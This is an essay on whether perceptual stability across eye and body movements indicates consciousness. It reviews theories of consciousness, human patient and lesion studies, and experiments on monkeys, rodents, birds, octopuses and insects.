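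In the discussion on the blog page *Symposium on Wayne Wu, "Against Division"*, Wu explains that an object appears spatially constant if its position does not change relative to some part of the body. When the eyes move, for example, a cup stays 8 degrees to the right relative to the head. On Wu's account, the brain does not also have to represent that the position is constant. He finds the relevant information in two parietal areas, one of which is the lateral intraparietal area, where Duhamel and colleagues first reported remapping.

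An argument that Milner and Goodale made in a debate about motion suggests a possible answer. A patient called LM, who had damage to the motion area MT, said that people were suddenly in one place or another but that she had not seen them move. Most researchers assign MT to the dorsal stream, so her case seems to show that this stream contributes to experience. Milner and Goodale suggested that MT is more like the primary visual cortex, which supplies information to both streams. Parietal areas might likewise work out where things are and pass the result to the areas that produce experience. Wu's argument shows that the information reaches experience, but not where the experience arises.

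Participants in the symposium raised another problem. A cat can be straight ahead of someone's chest but below their eyes. If the person consciously saw the cat's position relative to both, the cat should seem to be straight ahead and below at once. Wu replied that his view requires only that the constant relation be part of experience, and that attention may help determine which relations people notice. Miguel Angel Sebastian suggested instead that the brain unconsciously represents positions relative to the eyes and head, and uses them to compute a further, conscious representation. Wu thought this might be compatible with his view. It would, however, allow much of the correction for eye movements to be unconscious.

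A table still looks stationary to someone walking past it, even though its position relative to every part of their body changes. Wu's account, which is mainly about saccades, would need an addition to explain this. The brain might represent the table's position relative to the room, or it might keep updating the table's position relative to the body and treat the changes as due to the walk.

If Wu is right, conscious vision draws on the dorsal stream, but some of what the dorsal stream does may not be conscious. Wu himself has argued elsewhere that some of its representations are not. In *Dislocation, Not Dissociation*, Kozuch argues from neuroanatomy that the visual areas that produce conscious representations are distinct from those that drive movement. On either view, accurate reaching is therefore weak evidence of experience unless something else shows that the animal can also use the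 object's position for other purposes.

### What other theories imply

According to global workspace theory, a content becomes conscious when the brain makes it widely available to systems for memory, reasoning, report and action. In *Consciousness and the Brain* (2014), Stanislas Dehaene, one of the theory's main proponents, includes stabilisation for eye and head movements among the operations that the brain completes unconsciously before we see a scene. Bernard Baars, who originated the theory, included the stability of conscious contents among the properties he listed with Seth and Edelman. On this theory, the brain can correct for movement unconsciously, and an object's stable position becomes conscious only if the brain broadcasts it widely. An animal that could use the position only to aim its eyes would provide little evidence of such broadcasting, whereas one that could use it for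 many purposes would provide more.

Higher-order theories hold that a perceptual state is conscious only if the subject in some way represents being in that state. David Rosenthal's version, which is not specifically about eye movements, implies that an animal could represent a table as stationary without consciously seeing it. On this view, a test would have to look for signs that the animal is aware of its own perception. Pennartz and colleagues reject this requirement, because people with massive frontal damage can lose much of their ability to judge their own perception and still have sensory experience.

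Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory identifies consciousness with a certain kind of causal structure in a physical system. Andrew Haun and Tononi have used it to explain why space feels extended, which they trace to grid-like connections in the cortex, but their account does not cover stability during self-motion. Tononi and Christof Koch also argue that a conventional computer could simulate a human brain, and behave just as a person would, while having almost no consciousness. By that standard, a robot's ability to keep track of every object in a room would give no reason to think it conscious until someone had examined its hardware.

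## Can perceptual stability and consciousness come apart?

Burge's thesis that constancies can be unconscious implies that the brain could keep track of an object across the observer's own movements without the observer being aware of the object. Experiments on people can test this. If the brain can do so, perceptual stability does not require consciousness. Consciousness can also occur without perceptual stability. Someone who describes a world that lurches whenever their eyes move is conscious but lacks stability, and an animal that fails a test of stability might likewise be conscious.

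### Changes that people miss

Much of the evidence for correction without awareness comes from people who see an object but miss something about it. In a 1979 study by Bruce Bridgeman and colleagues, people pointed accurately at the new position of a target that had jumped during a saccade, even when they had not noticed the jump. Melvyn Goodale, Denis Pélisson and Claude Prablanc reported a similar result in 1986. Their participants reached for a light without seeing their own hand, and the hand went to the light's new position although they did not notice that the light had moved.

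Suppose a target 10 degrees to the right jumps to 12 degrees while the eyes are moving. If the eyes land at 10 degrees, the target's image is 2 degrees to the right of the line of sight. Adding this to the eye position gives 12 degrees, which is all a person needs to point accurately. To notice the jump, they also have to compare 12 degrees with a memory of 10. People may therefore point to 12 degrees, and consciously see the target there, without noticing that it jumped.

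The brain may also correct actions and perception separately. *Corollary Discharge Failure in an Oculomotor Task Is Related to Delusional Ideation* compared two tasks in healthy people. One task required a corollary discharge to plan the second of two saccades, and the other required it to judge whether a target had moved during a saccade. How much people used the signal in one task did not predict how much they used it in the other. If there are two signals, a reach could be accurate even when perception is wrong. But two noisy measurements can fail to correlate even if they depend on the same signal.

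Eye movements can also follow a direction of motion that people do not report. Spering, Pomplun and Carrasco (2011) used mirrors to show each eye a different striped pattern, for example one drifting right and one drifting up. One eye had already looked at its pattern for a second and a half, which made that pattern look weaker. The eight observers had no instructions about eye movements. On 57% of trials, their eyes drifted diagonally, along the average of the two directions, but the observers never reported diagonal motion. They always reported it when the researchers showed them a pattern that moved diagonally. In another version, five observers had to choose a single direction. They chose a diagonal on 1.7% of trials, but their eyes moved diagonally on 61%.

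The observers could see both patterns, though. Eyes can turn in only one direction at a time, so the brain may have averaged two motions that the observers consciously saw, rather than representing a third that they didn't see. Kozuch mentions a related objection to such arguments, that the information guiding an action may be part of experience but hard for the person to discover.

The task also did not require any correction for self-motion, so it is more useful as a warning about inferring what an animal or a patient perceives from their eye movements. *Acting without seeing* (Spering and Carrasco, 2015) reviews further evidence that eye movements and perception can diverge.

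### Objects that people do not see

To fully test whether perceptual stability needs consciousness, an experiment has to keep people from consciously seeing the object at all. If they see the object and miss only a change in it, their brains may be correcting the position of something they already consciously see.

*Emotional faces guide the eyes in the absence of awareness* meets this condition. Observers' eyes moved towards fearful faces and away from angry ones, although the researchers had suppressed the faces from awareness. Upside-down angry faces did not have this effect, so simple differences between the images probably do not explain the eye movements. However, the brain can turn the eyes towards a face using only the face's position on the retina, without correcting for a movement the observer has already made.

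In *Colour constancy for an unseen surface*, Norman, Akins and colleagues tested a perceptual correction for lighting rather than self-motion. Colour constancy is the ability to see a surface as the same colour under different lights, even though the light it reflects changes. They briefly showed ten people a coloured shape under one simulated light, then a ring under another. The ring made the shape invisible, and participants had to identify the ring's colour as quickly as possible.

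A blue ring matched the hidden shape's surface colour, so the two would have looked the same under the same light, while a green ring matched the light that the shape actually sent to the eye. People responded faster to the surface match than to the light match, by about 26 milliseconds when the shape appeared for 12.5 milliseconds and by about 31 when it appeared for 37.5. The brain apparently allowed for the lighting of a surface that people did not see.

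In separate sessions, the participants tried to detect the hidden shape. Their average sensitivity was −0.006 for the shorter presentation and 0.186 for the longer one, on a scale similar to d′ where zero means chance. Neither differed significantly from zero. With ten participants, this is weak evidence that nobody saw the longer presentation, and two of them could detect it. Nobody could detect the shorter one, so a few glimpses of the shape are unlikely to explain the whole effect. The effect also remained when the participants could not predict whether the light would change.

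More recently, *Perceiving surface reflectance requires attention* used visual search to test whether surface colour is available before people attend to an object. The conclusion in its title is compatible with the earlier result, because Norman and colleagues told their participants where to attend, and people can attend to a place without seeing what appears there.

Another experiment came closer to testing perceptual stability, because the patients moved their eyes after an object appeared in their blind field. Ritchie, Hunt and Sahraie (2012), in *Trans-saccadic priming in hemianopia*, tested a 62-year-old man, P03, who was blind in the right half of his visual field after a stroke, and a 26-year-old woman, H3, who was blind in the upper right quarter. A striped patch appeared in the blind area for 50 milliseconds. After it disappeared, the patient made a saccade that brought the patch's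 former location into the area where they could see. After each trial, the patients said whether a patch had appeared, guessing if necessary. If they said yes, they also said whether they had been aware of it.

Both patients answered correctly about 70% of the time when their eyes stayed still. On trials when P03 correctly detected the patch, he reported awareness 38% of the time if his eyes stayed still and 86% of the time if he made the saccade that would have brought it into view. When he made an upward saccade, which kept the patch's location in the blind area, he reported awareness 11% of the time. H3's rate of reported awareness rose from 71% to 80% with the corresponding saccade. The brain seemed to have updated its stored location for the patch to account for the eye movement.

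Ritchie and colleagues suspected that the shifted record would help more if something then appeared at the expected place. To test this, they followed the blind-field patch with a very dim one at the same place on the screen. The dim patch was still there after the saccade, when it fell where the patient could see. The table shows each patient's sensitivity (d′) to the two patches. The last column shows what the sensitivity to both together would be if the patches gave independent information and the patient combined it perfectly. This is the square root of the sum of the two squared sensitivities.

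| Patient | Blind-field patch alone | Dim patch alone | Both patches | Expected from combining them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P03 | 2.28 | 0.40 | 4.62 | 2.31 |
| H3 | 2.54 | 0.66 | 4.00 | 2.62 |

Both patients did much better than this simple combination predicts, so the first patch seems to have made them more sensitive to the second. The exact figures for the two patches together are uncertain because the patients made almost no mistakes and P03 completed only 50 trials.

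The last experiment tested whether the location of the blind-field patch mattered. The dim patch was now tilted, and the patients had to say which way. P03 was right on 90% of trials when the blind-field patch had appeared in the same place on the screen as the dim patch, and on 71% when it had appeared elsewhere. H3 was right on 80% and 68% of these trials, and on 69% when there was no blind-field patch. The eyes moved between the two patches, so even patches in the same place on the screen fell on different parts of the retina. Attention moves to the target of a saccade just before the eyes do. This shift might have raised awareness in the first experiment, but it alone could not explain a benefit that depended on where the blind-field patch had appeared.

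The effect of location does not require a very precise correction. The two possible places were one above the other and P03's saccade was horizontal, so the upper place was still the upper one after his eyes moved. Even a crude signal that something had appeared high up would have directed his attention correctly.

A more serious objection is that the patients were often aware of something. P03 explained that he "couldn't see anything but just felt like something was there", and H3 said much the same. Phillips would presumably regard such reports as signs of very poor conscious vision. In the two later experiments, the patients were not asked about their awareness on each trial, so the trials on which they felt something could account for much of the benefit. The experiments are still evidence that the brain can correct for eye movements without normal visual experience of the object, but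 they do not establish that it can do so without any experience.

Damage elsewhere can have the opposite effect. People are normally slower to return their attention to a place they have just checked, and after a saccade this slowing still applies to the same place in the world. Ritchie and colleagues cite an experiment in which patients with damage to the right parietal lobe showed the slowing only at the old position on the retina. These patients were conscious, but their brains had not updated the location.

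### Seeing a world that moves

The clearest case of awareness without perceptual stability is that of R.W., a patient whom Thomas Haarmeier, Peter Thier and colleagues described in 1997. When his eyes followed a moving target, he saw the stationary world behind it move. These eye movements, called smooth pursuit, sweep the image of the background across the retina in the opposite direction. According to *Does Chronic Idiopathic Dizziness Reflect an Impairment of Sensory Predictions of Self-Motion?* (Pomper, Gebert and colleagues, 2013), R.W. had damage to the parietal and occipital lobes on both sides and could not predict this image motion at all. He experienced the result as disabling dizziness, his only complaint.

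Pomper and colleagues measured the prediction by asking people to follow a dot at 12 degrees per second while a background of other dots appeared briefly. They varied the speed of the background to find out when it looked stationary, and calculated:

gain = (speed of pursuit − background speed that looks stationary) ÷ speed of pursuit

If the brain allows fully for the eye movement, a background at rest looks stationary and the gain is 1. If the eyes move at 12 degrees per second and the background has to move with them at 1.2 degrees per second to look stationary, the gain is (12 − 1.2) ÷ 12 = 0.9. Someone whose brain made no prediction would have a gain of 0, and would see the background as stationary only if it moved with their eyes at the same speed.

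Healthy people have a gain slightly below 1, so the background appears to slip a little against the direction of pursuit. The researchers expected a lower gain in 15 people with long-lasting unexplained dizziness, but found no difference from 21 healthy people. R.W.'s problem is evidently not common among dizzy patients. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2017), in *Disrupted pursuit compensation during self-motion perception in early Alzheimer's disease*, did find a weaker correction for pursuit in Alzheimer's patients who judged their heading from optic flow.

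R.W.'s case shows that a person can be conscious while reporting that the world is moving. But the failure affected what he saw during smooth pursuit, and he became dizzy because he saw the world move when it should have been still. He may still have had a fairly complete sense of where he was and what was around him. His case is therefore strong evidence that visual awareness can survive the loss of one correction, but much weaker evidence that it can survive without any stable sense of one's surroundings.

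Damage to the thalamus can disturb the brain's correction for saccades. Ostendorf, Liebermann and Ploner (2013), in *A role of the human thalamus in predicting the perceptual consequences*, followed up a patient they described in 2010. He had a small lesion in the right central thalamus, close to the human counterpart of the relay that Sommer and Wurtz found in monkeys. When he made saccades in one direction, he tended to see a target jump backwards, as if his brain registered the eye movement as smaller than it was.

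The later study compared 14 patients with strokes in the thalamus with 20 healthy people. A target disappeared during a saccade and reappeared a quarter of a second later in a different place, and participants said which way it had moved. Saccades are never perfectly accurate, so the target's image can be off-centre when the eyes land even if the target has not moved. Healthy people allowed for these errors. Seven patients' judgements depended on how far their eyes had missed the target, so they partly mistook their own errors for movements of the target.

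Poor performance was most closely linked with damage to the right central thalamus, but the statistical map behind this finding was not corrected for multiple comparisons. Some patients had more trouble with saccades towards the damaged side and others with saccades away from it. More importantly for the stability indicator, the participants judged a single dot in an otherwise dark room, and 13 of the 14 patients had a normal neurological examination when tested. Ostendorf and colleagues do not report that the patients saw ordinary rooms jump. In a lit room, landmarks might compensate for a faulty signal, as they did for the volunteers with weakened eye muscles.

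People with psychosis have a similar difficulty. *Abnormal Oculomotor Corollary Discharge Signaling as a Trans-diagnostic Mechanism of Psychosis* compared 49 people with schizophrenia or schizoaffective disorder, 36 people with bipolar disorder and psychosis, and 40 healthy people on much the same task. Both patient groups were less sensitive to the target's displacement than the healthy group. People can therefore have a weak correction for eye movements while fully awake and able to describe what they see.

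In oscillopsia, the whole scene seems to bounce or swing. It can happen when the balance organs stop working, because the eyes no longer turn to compensate for head movements. It can also happen when illness makes the eyes swing back and forth involuntarily (nystagmus). *Eye Movement Compensation and Spatial Updating in Visual Prosthetics* reviews the main hypothesis, that the bouncing comes from a mismatch between the intended and actual positions of the eyes. The mismatch can also cause nausea and vertigo.

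Yet people who have had nystagmus since infancy usually don't see the scene swing, as Matt Dunn explained in a talk at the *AVA Spring Meeting, Qinetiq, Farnborough April 15, 2019*. This may be partly because their brains respond less to motion. *Dissociable effects of medication on visual–vestibular brain excitability by visual motion stimuli* describes reduced activity in the motion area MT in people with this condition, and reduced sensitivity to motion in people whose balance organs have failed on both sides.

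A person or an animal could stop seeing the world bounce while moving either because the brain corrects for the movement or because it has become bad at detecting motion of any kind. A test of stability should therefore include objects that really move and check that the subject notices them.

### Flashes that follow the eyes

Some people who have lost their sight have an implant that makes them see spots of light by stimulating the retina, the optic nerve or the brain. Many of these systems get their picture from a camera fixed to glasses. When the wearer's eyes turn, the camera keeps pointing the same way, but the spots seem to move with the eyes.

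This happens because the brain locates an object by adding its position on the retina to the position of the eyes. Suppose a lamp is straight ahead and the camera points at it. The implant stimulates the centre of the retina, at 0 degrees. If the eyes have turned 10 degrees to the right, the brain adds 10 to 0, and the lamp seems to be 10 degrees to the right. The brain still corrects for the eye movement, but the correction is wrong because the image did not shift on the retina.

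An eye tracker can solve this by selecting a different part of the camera's picture whenever the eyes move. With the eyes 10 degrees to the right, the lamp should stimulate a point 10 degrees to the left of the centre, and −10 + 10 = 0. Titchener, Shivdasani and colleagues (2018), in *Gaze Compensation as a Technique for Improving Hand–Eye Coordination in Prosthetic Vision*, tested this on seven sighted people, who had to touch a white circle on a screen while wearing a headset that reduced a camera's view to 42 spots of light.

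The correction made pointing more accurate for six of the seven participants. Horizontal eye position accounted for about half the variation in horizontal pointing error without the correction, and almost none with it. However, the participants were imitating implant users, and the researchers measured where they pointed, not whether the circle seemed to stay still. Some real users ignore where the spots appear and use the device only to detect light, turning their heads to find its source.

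The implants show that a conscious person can see an unstable world even when the brain's own correction works normally. A patient or an animal might likewise fail a stability test because of a problem with the eyes or the equipment.

### A pattern that seems to jump

Healthy people can also lose perceptual stability for a particular stimulus. *Inability to pursue nonrigid motion produces instability of spatial perception* (Koerfer, Watson and Lappe, 2024) describes such a stimulus, a small whirlpool that travels across a field of dots. The dots inside it rotate but do not travel with it. New dots join at the front and others drop out at the back, much as a gust of wind moves across a field of grass.

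Fifteen people could not follow the whirlpool smoothly with their eyes. They followed it with a series of accurate saccades, and the whirlpool seemed to jump forwards with each one. To measure the jump, the researchers moved the whirlpool backwards during every saccade and let the participants adjust the distance until the motion looked smooth. At 10 degrees per second, the whirlpool had to move back by about 67% of the saccade's size, and at 5 degrees per second by about 30%. When people kept their eyes still, the motion looked smooth with almost no displacement.

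Koerfer and colleagues suggest that perception predicts where the whirlpool will be after the saccade as if it had stopped while the brain prepared and made the eye movement. The expected jump is then:

perceived jump = speed of the whirlpool × (time to prepare the saccade + time to make it)

If preparation takes about 0.1 seconds and the movement takes 0.05, a whirlpool travelling at 10 degrees per second should seem to jump by 10 × 0.15 = 1.5 degrees. One participant's answers at that speed gave exactly this figure. When a red dot travelled beside the whirlpool, people could follow the dot smoothly, and the whirlpool no longer seemed to jump.

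The observers failed to keep track of one object across their own eye movements. Because the whirlpool really does move, this is not a failure of perceptual stability in the strict sense of seeing stationary objects as stationary. Their saccades landed where the whirlpool was even though they saw it jump, so eye movements can be accurate while the percept is unstable. Healthy people do not always see the world as perfectly still in other conditions either. *Motion perception during saccadic eye movements* (2000) reports that observers sensed the motion of coarse patterns during saccades.

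### How much damage do these cases do?

These cases are consistent with the claim that conscious subjects usually have perceptual stability. Patients like R.W. are rare, and healthy people lose stability only slightly or with unusual displays. But failing a test of stability does not show that a subject lacks consciousness, since R.W., people with oscillopsia and implant users can all say what they see.

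The claim that perceptual stability requires consciousness is less plausible. Ritchie and colleagues provide the most relevant evidence against it, although their patients' vague awareness leaves room for doubt. Norman and colleagues make a stronger case that an object can be invisible, but their evidence concerns colour. Together, the two studies make it plausible that the brain can correct the position of an unseen object, as we would expect from Burge's thesis.

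The greatest difficulty for anyone designing a test is the claim that behaviour can reveal perceptual stability. In the pointing experiments, the hand goes to the target's new position while the person thinks that the target never moved. With the whirlpool, the eyes land on the target while the person sees it jump. In both cases, someone who watched only the hand or the eyes would be wrong about what the person perceived. It would be better to train the subject to indicate whether the scene itself moved, as in the lever task for animals.

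The experiments on unseen objects also can't show whether stability is more common in conscious systems than in unconscious ones, because they only compare objects that an awake person sees with objects that the same person doesn't see. P03 was not aware of most features of the patch, but he was awake and could see half of his surroundings. His brain may have been able to correct the patch's position only because it was already keeping a conscious scene stable. To learn whether stability is more common in conscious systems, researchers would need to compare whole systems.

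### One correction or the whole survey?

Pennartz would probably reply to Burge that a single constancy is not a situational survey, and the same reply would apply to these findings. Neither case shows that consciousness and a situational survey can occur separately. R.W. lost one correction but may have kept the rest of his survey. In P03, one blind-field patch benefited from a correction, but nobody showed that he could use its position for anything beyond detecting or judging another patch.

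The reply is reasonable, but it could be used to explain away any result. If the brain corrects the position of an unseen object, a defender can always call this an isolated signal. The reply is testable only if researchers decide in advance what counts as part of a survey. On Pennartz's account, a position that is part of a survey should be available together with information from other senses, and for a goal that the person did not have when the object appeared.

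Patients like P03 could take part in such a test, because they can see normally in one part of the visual field and not in another. The patient would wear a headset that tracks the eyes and shows a virtual room. An object would appear briefly in the blind area, and the patient would then take a step to the side. After the step, the patient would do one of three things without knowing beforehand which it would be:

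- look at the place where the object had been;
- say whether a sound came from that place;
- choose a path across the room, having just learned whether to reach the object or avoid it.

The patient would do the same with faint objects in the sighted area. The researchers would adjust the contrast of these objects until the patient could look back at their locations as accurately as at those of objects in the blind area. Poorer information about location alone could then not explain any remaining difference on the sound and path tasks.

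A correction that works for a saccade in a dark laboratory may not work for someone walking through a room. Ritchie and colleagues kept their patients' heads in a chin rest, as most researchers do in such experiments. Mudrik, Hirschhorn and Korisky (2024) argue in *Taking consciousness for real* that methods for studying conscious and unconscious processing have moved too far from everyday conditions, and that more natural experiments in other fields have sometimes overturned earlier hypotheses.

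The patient would rate their awareness of the object on every trial, on a scale that includes a bare feeling that something was there. Ratings are noisy, so a few trials rated "nothing" would still involve some awareness. Rather than pick out those trials afterwards, the researchers should first find objects that the patient almost never reports and use those throughout. They would also have to confirm with the eye tracker that the object stayed in the blind area. In *Eye metrics often reflect visual conscious awareness, conscious content, and neural processing*, some patients who were mostly unaware of blind-field images saw them because they had looked directly at them.

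Asking the patient about awareness may make them attend to the object and think about where it was. The researchers could therefore omit the question in some sessions and estimate awareness from eye measures, after checking these measures against the patient's own reports.

If Pennartz's reply is right, the patient should be able to look at where an unseen object was, but should do much worse with unseen objects than with faint visible ones when matching them to a sound or choosing a path. If the patient did all three tasks equally well with unseen objects, the brain would be using them in the way a survey is supposed to allow, and the reply would be much weaker. If the patient looked at the right place after a saccade but not after a step, unconscious correction would seem to be limited to eye movements, and tracking objects while walking would be better evidence of consciousness than tracking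 them across saccades.

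## What do animals show, and how could they be tested?

A person can say whether an object jumped or stayed still, but an animal first has to learn how to report this. Rhesus monkeys have learned to do so, and they provide the best evidence from any animal that a corollary discharge affects perception as well as movement.

### Monkeys that report a jump

Cavanaugh, Berman and colleagues (2016), in *Saccadic Corollary Discharge Underlies Stable Visual Perception*, trained two monkeys on a version of the displacement task used with people. In the dark, the monkey looked at a spot of laser light while a second spot appeared 8 degrees to the left or right. When the first spot went out, the monkey made a saccade to the second. During the saccade, the second spot disappeared, then reappeared up to 2 degrees to one side. The monkey then moved a bar left or right to indicate which way the spot had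 jumped, and earned a drink for a correct answer. Training took four to nine months.

The researchers used many such answers to calculate the displacement at which the monkey was equally likely to choose left or right. They took this to be the point where the spot seemed not to have moved. They then injected muscimol, a drug that temporarily silences nerve cells, into the thalamic relay for the corollary discharge.

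In one example, this point was close to zero on the days before and after the injection. With the relay silenced, the spot seemed still when it had jumped 0.77 degrees against the direction of the saccade. If the eyes had landed at exactly 8 degrees, the spot's image would be at −0.77 degrees on the retina. For the spot to seem to be at 8 degrees, the brain would have to register an eye position of 8.77 degrees (−0.77 + 8.77 = 8). The monkey answered as if its eyes had turned about 10% farther than they had.

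Letting this point shift gave a significantly better fit to the monkeys' answers in 16 of 24 experiments, two of which used salt water instead of the drug. The point shifted forwards after some injections and backwards after others. The researchers suspect that the relay contains a map of possible saccades, and that each small injection disturbed a different part of it. The size of the shift also depended on the type of curve they fitted, although a separate measure of the monkeys' errors showed the same change.

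After the injections, the monkeys' saccades varied no more than they normally do from day to day, so changes in the saccades themselves do not explain the effect. The monkeys also did not seem to be judging only how far the spot was from the centre of their gaze. If they had been, they would have mistaken their own inaccurate saccades for jumps of the spot, as some of the stroke patients studied by Ostendorf and colleagues partly did. Silencing the relay caused no general shift towards this mistake.

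In 12 further experiments, the researchers lit the background on some trials. This did not reduce the monkeys' error, and typically increased it for saccades away from the injected side. The result is puzzling because a visible background should help if monkeys use landmarks as people do. Volunteers with weakened eye muscles saw a light in the right place as soon as the room lights were on. The monkeys may have learned to ignore everything except the spot. They had practised for months in the dark, where a background could not help them, and in eight of the experiments the background was a pattern of dots that changed from trial to trial.

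This experiment shows that interfering with a corollary discharge changes an animal's report about whether something moved, which no recording of brain activity could show. But the report concerned a single spot, so it does not show that a whole room would have seemed to lurch. After months of training, an animal may also answer out of habit.

Untrained errors are useful because a monkey may learn the right answer to a task to get a drink, but it has no such reason to acquire a human illusion. People misjudge the position of a light that flashes around the time of a saccade. *Two-Dimensional Perisaccadic Visual Mislocalization in Rhesus Macaque Monkeys* (Baumann and Hafed, 2025) describes a way to study the same error in three monkeys. As soon as a saccade began, a flash appeared at one of three places beyond its target. If monkeys and people make the same mistakes, they probably correct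 for eye movements in similar ways.

### Rats and mice

Rats and mice investigate an object that someone has moved and ignore one that has stayed put, but memory for places could explain this. Pennartz and colleagues add that rats can attend to four places on the floor of a maze at once and run to whichever one a signal indicates. This suggests that a rat can monitor several parts of its surroundings, but it does not show how they appear to the rat when it moves.

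They also rely on Ian Whishaw's finding that rats without a cortex could turn towards a touch on the snout but not on the rest of the body. The snout is always at the front of the head, but the direction of the tail changes whenever the rat bends, so to turn towards a touch on the tail, the rat must combine the touch's location on the skin with its own posture. This is much like adding eye position to retinal position, and the rats may have lost the ability to combine information in this way. But the evidence is about touch, and an animal without a cortex has lost many other abilities too.

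Recordings from intact mice are more informative about vision. Miura and Scanziani (2022), in *Distinguishing externally from saccade-induced motion in visual cortex*, compared real saccades with "pseudo-saccades", in which the mouse's eyes were still and a striped pattern jumped on a screen, shifting the image on the retina as a saccade would. They also recorded saccades in front of a blank grey screen, where the eyes moved but the image hardly changed.

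Many cells in the primary visual cortex responded both when the pattern moved and when the eyes moved, often more strongly to one direction than the other. But a cell's preferred direction for pattern motion did not predict its preferred direction for eye movements (the correlation among 128 cells was 0.04). When a mouse makes a saccade across a real scene, the two responses combine, so the overall pattern of activity differs from the one that the same image motion causes when something outside moves.

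Part of the response did not come from the eyes. After the researchers blocked all signals from both retinas, 97 of 225 cells still responded to saccades, and 67 of those distinguished between the two directions. The researchers traced this input to the pulvinar, a part of the thalamus. Activity in the mouse's visual cortex therefore contains enough information for other areas to work out whether the eye or the world moved, so the cortex does more than cancel the motion that a saccade causes. We can't tell from these recordings whether the mouse uses this information, because it did not have to judge anything.

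Running raises the same problem as eye movements. In *A genetically defined tecto-thalamic pathway drives a system of superior-colliculus-dependent visual cortices*, mice ran on a treadmill while dots moved past at a speed that depended on how fast they ran. After a week, the researchers sometimes replayed the dots from an earlier trial, so their motion no longer matched the running. The superior colliculus and the cortical areas that depend on it responded differently to the two kinds of motion.

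The balance organs also contribute. According to the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre, a neuroscience institute in London, its researchers predicted that a mouse's visual cortex would receive an error signal through the vestibular pathway if the mouse's running speed did not match the speed of its head. Their further experiments, published in 2025, confirmed this. Keeping a mouse's head fixed while it runs on a treadmill therefore creates a conflict that the mouse would never meet when running freely.

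Mice have a practical reason to distinguish their own motion from an object's, because a dark shape grows on the retina both when a mouse approaches a refuge and when a predator approaches the mouse. *Loom response in mouse superior colliculus depends on sensorimotor context* compared these cases in virtual reality, where the same object either stood still as the mouse ran towards it or moved towards the mouse. Vision dominated activity in the upper layers of the superior colliculus, while running had more influence in the deeper layers.

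Areas that help select actions also receive such information. Nagy, Takeuchi and Berényi (2018), in *Coding of self-motion-induced and self-independent visual motion in the rat dorsomedial striatum*, recorded from the dorsomedial striatum of freely moving rats. Almost half of the cells there responded to visual motion that matched the rat's own movement, and many of them also signalled where the rat was. Only a small group of fast-firing cells responded to visual motion independent of the rat's movement.

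Rodents evidently have much of the neural machinery needed to perceive a stable visual world, spread across several parts of the brain. But behavioural evidence is missing, because none of these studies tested whether a rat or a mouse could report, through its behaviour, whether the scene had moved.

### Birds, fish and octopuses

Pennartz and colleagues conclude that both rodents and birds score positively on all six indicators, although they want more evidence for many of them. This seems too generous for birds on the stability indicator. The main evidence they give concerns object permanence, which a bird can show while sitting still. A bird flying past a branch has to allow for its own motion to see the branch as stationary.

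They also mention grey parrots that can indicate that something in a group of objects has changed, and what it was. This comes closer because the bird has to keep track of a scene with several objects. An experimenter could adapt the task by making the parrot walk to a new perch between looks. If it then reported only changes to the objects, and not changes in its view, it would have to be allowing for its own movement or recognising the arrangement from another side.

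Many birds avoid part of the problem by holding their heads still. A walking pigeon thrusts its head forward and then keeps it fixed relative to the ground while its body catches up. In 1978, Barrie Frost showed that pigeons mostly stop doing this on a treadmill, where they walk but the room does not move past them. The bobbing therefore serves to steady the image on the retina and is not just a by-product of walking. A pigeon might do well in a test of stability because that image hardly moved, so experimenters would need to measure its head movements.

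Fish also have a corollary discharge. Larval zebrafish swim in short bursts, and *A synaptic corollary discharge signal suppresses midbrain visual processing during saccade-like locomotion* (Ali, Lischka and colleagues, 2023) found that a movement-related signal suppresses visual processing in the midbrain during these bursts. This would stop the fish from reacting to the sweep of the image, but it would not give the fish information about where things are once it has stopped.

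The octopus is an interesting case because its large brain evolved separately from those of vertebrates. Pennartz and colleagues did not assess octopuses, partly because so little is known about how they would score. But a 1960 experiment by the zoologist Martin Wells bears on whether their perception is stable. An octopus's balance organs keep its slit-shaped pupils level however its body tilts. Wells removed these organs from octopuses that had learned to tell horizontal rectangles from vertical ones. Their eyes no longer stayed level, and they confused the shapes, as if they were judging by the angle of the image on the retina without allowing for the tilt of their eyes. So an intact octopus seems to see a horizontal bar as horizontal because a reflex keeps its eyes level, not because its perception corrects for tilt.

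### Flies and dragonflies

Behavioural experiments had already shown that a fruit fly ignores the image motion that its own turns cause. In 2015, Gaby Maimon and colleagues found electrical evidence of how it does so. In flying *Drosophila*, they recorded from visual cells that respond when the whole image moves. During a rapid turn, these cells received an input related to the movement, with the right sign and timing to oppose the response the turn would normally cause. The input arrived even when the fly was looking at a blank screen, with no image motion to cancel. Cells that respond to small objects also received an input during turns, but about 70 milliseconds after the wings changed their stroke, so it may have come from the fly sensing that it had turned.

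*Quantitative Predictions Orchestrate Visual Signaling in Drosophila (2017)* argues that the cells control head movements that steady the fly's gaze. When the fly turns, it has to switch off this reflex for the main axis of rotation, or its head would resist the turn. The motor input cancels the cells' expected response to rotation about that axis but leaves them sensitive to rotation about others, so the fly can still react if a gust tips it sideways mid-turn.

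But the system does not work equally for every turn. Fischer and Schnell (2022) found in *Multiple mechanisms mediate the suppression of motion vision during escape maneuvers* that when a fly turns to escape a looming object, the input suppresses motion responses in only some of the cells. This looks like a set of separate adjustments to particular reflexes rather than a general record of which surrounding objects are stationary, because such a record should not depend on why the fly turns.

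Dragonflies do something more demanding when they hunt. A dragonfly catches an insect in flight in about half a second, turning its body as it closes in so that it can strike from below. Each turn would swing the prey's image across its eyes if its head turned with its body. Matteo Mischiati, Anthony Leonardo and colleagues put reflective markers on dragonflies and filmed them chasing fruit flies or a bead on a pulley. According to HHMI, the research institute where they worked, the dragonfly turns its head to keep the prey in the sharpest part of its view, and does so too quickly to be reacting to a shift in the image. It must be predicting how its own turn will move the image. If the image still shifts, the dragonfly can tell that the prey has changed course.

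This prediction concerns a particular object and combines the dragonfly's movement with the prey's. It still falls short of perceptual stability, because the dragonfly prevents the image from shifting and so has little need to interpret a shift. The chase also involves only one target and one goal, and the experiment does not show that the dragonfly keeps track of other objects it passes, such as reeds.

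### Do insects have experience?

In 2016, Andrew Barron and Colin Klein argued that insects have a basic form of subjective experience. They started from Merker's view that the vertebrate midbrain supports experience by simulating a moving body in a stable world. They argued that parts of the insect brain, including the central complex, do a similar job, so if such a simulation is enough for experience in vertebrates, it should also be enough in insects.

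There is good evidence that the central complex does more than cancel reflexes. In 2015, Johannes Seelig and Vivek Jayaraman found that activity in a ring-shaped part of it follows the direction a fruit fly is facing. The activity shifts round the ring as the fly turns, even in the dark, when the fly has only its own movements to go by. A fly therefore has something like a compass, which it could use to work out where things are relative to its surroundings, although the compass does not represent the things themselves.

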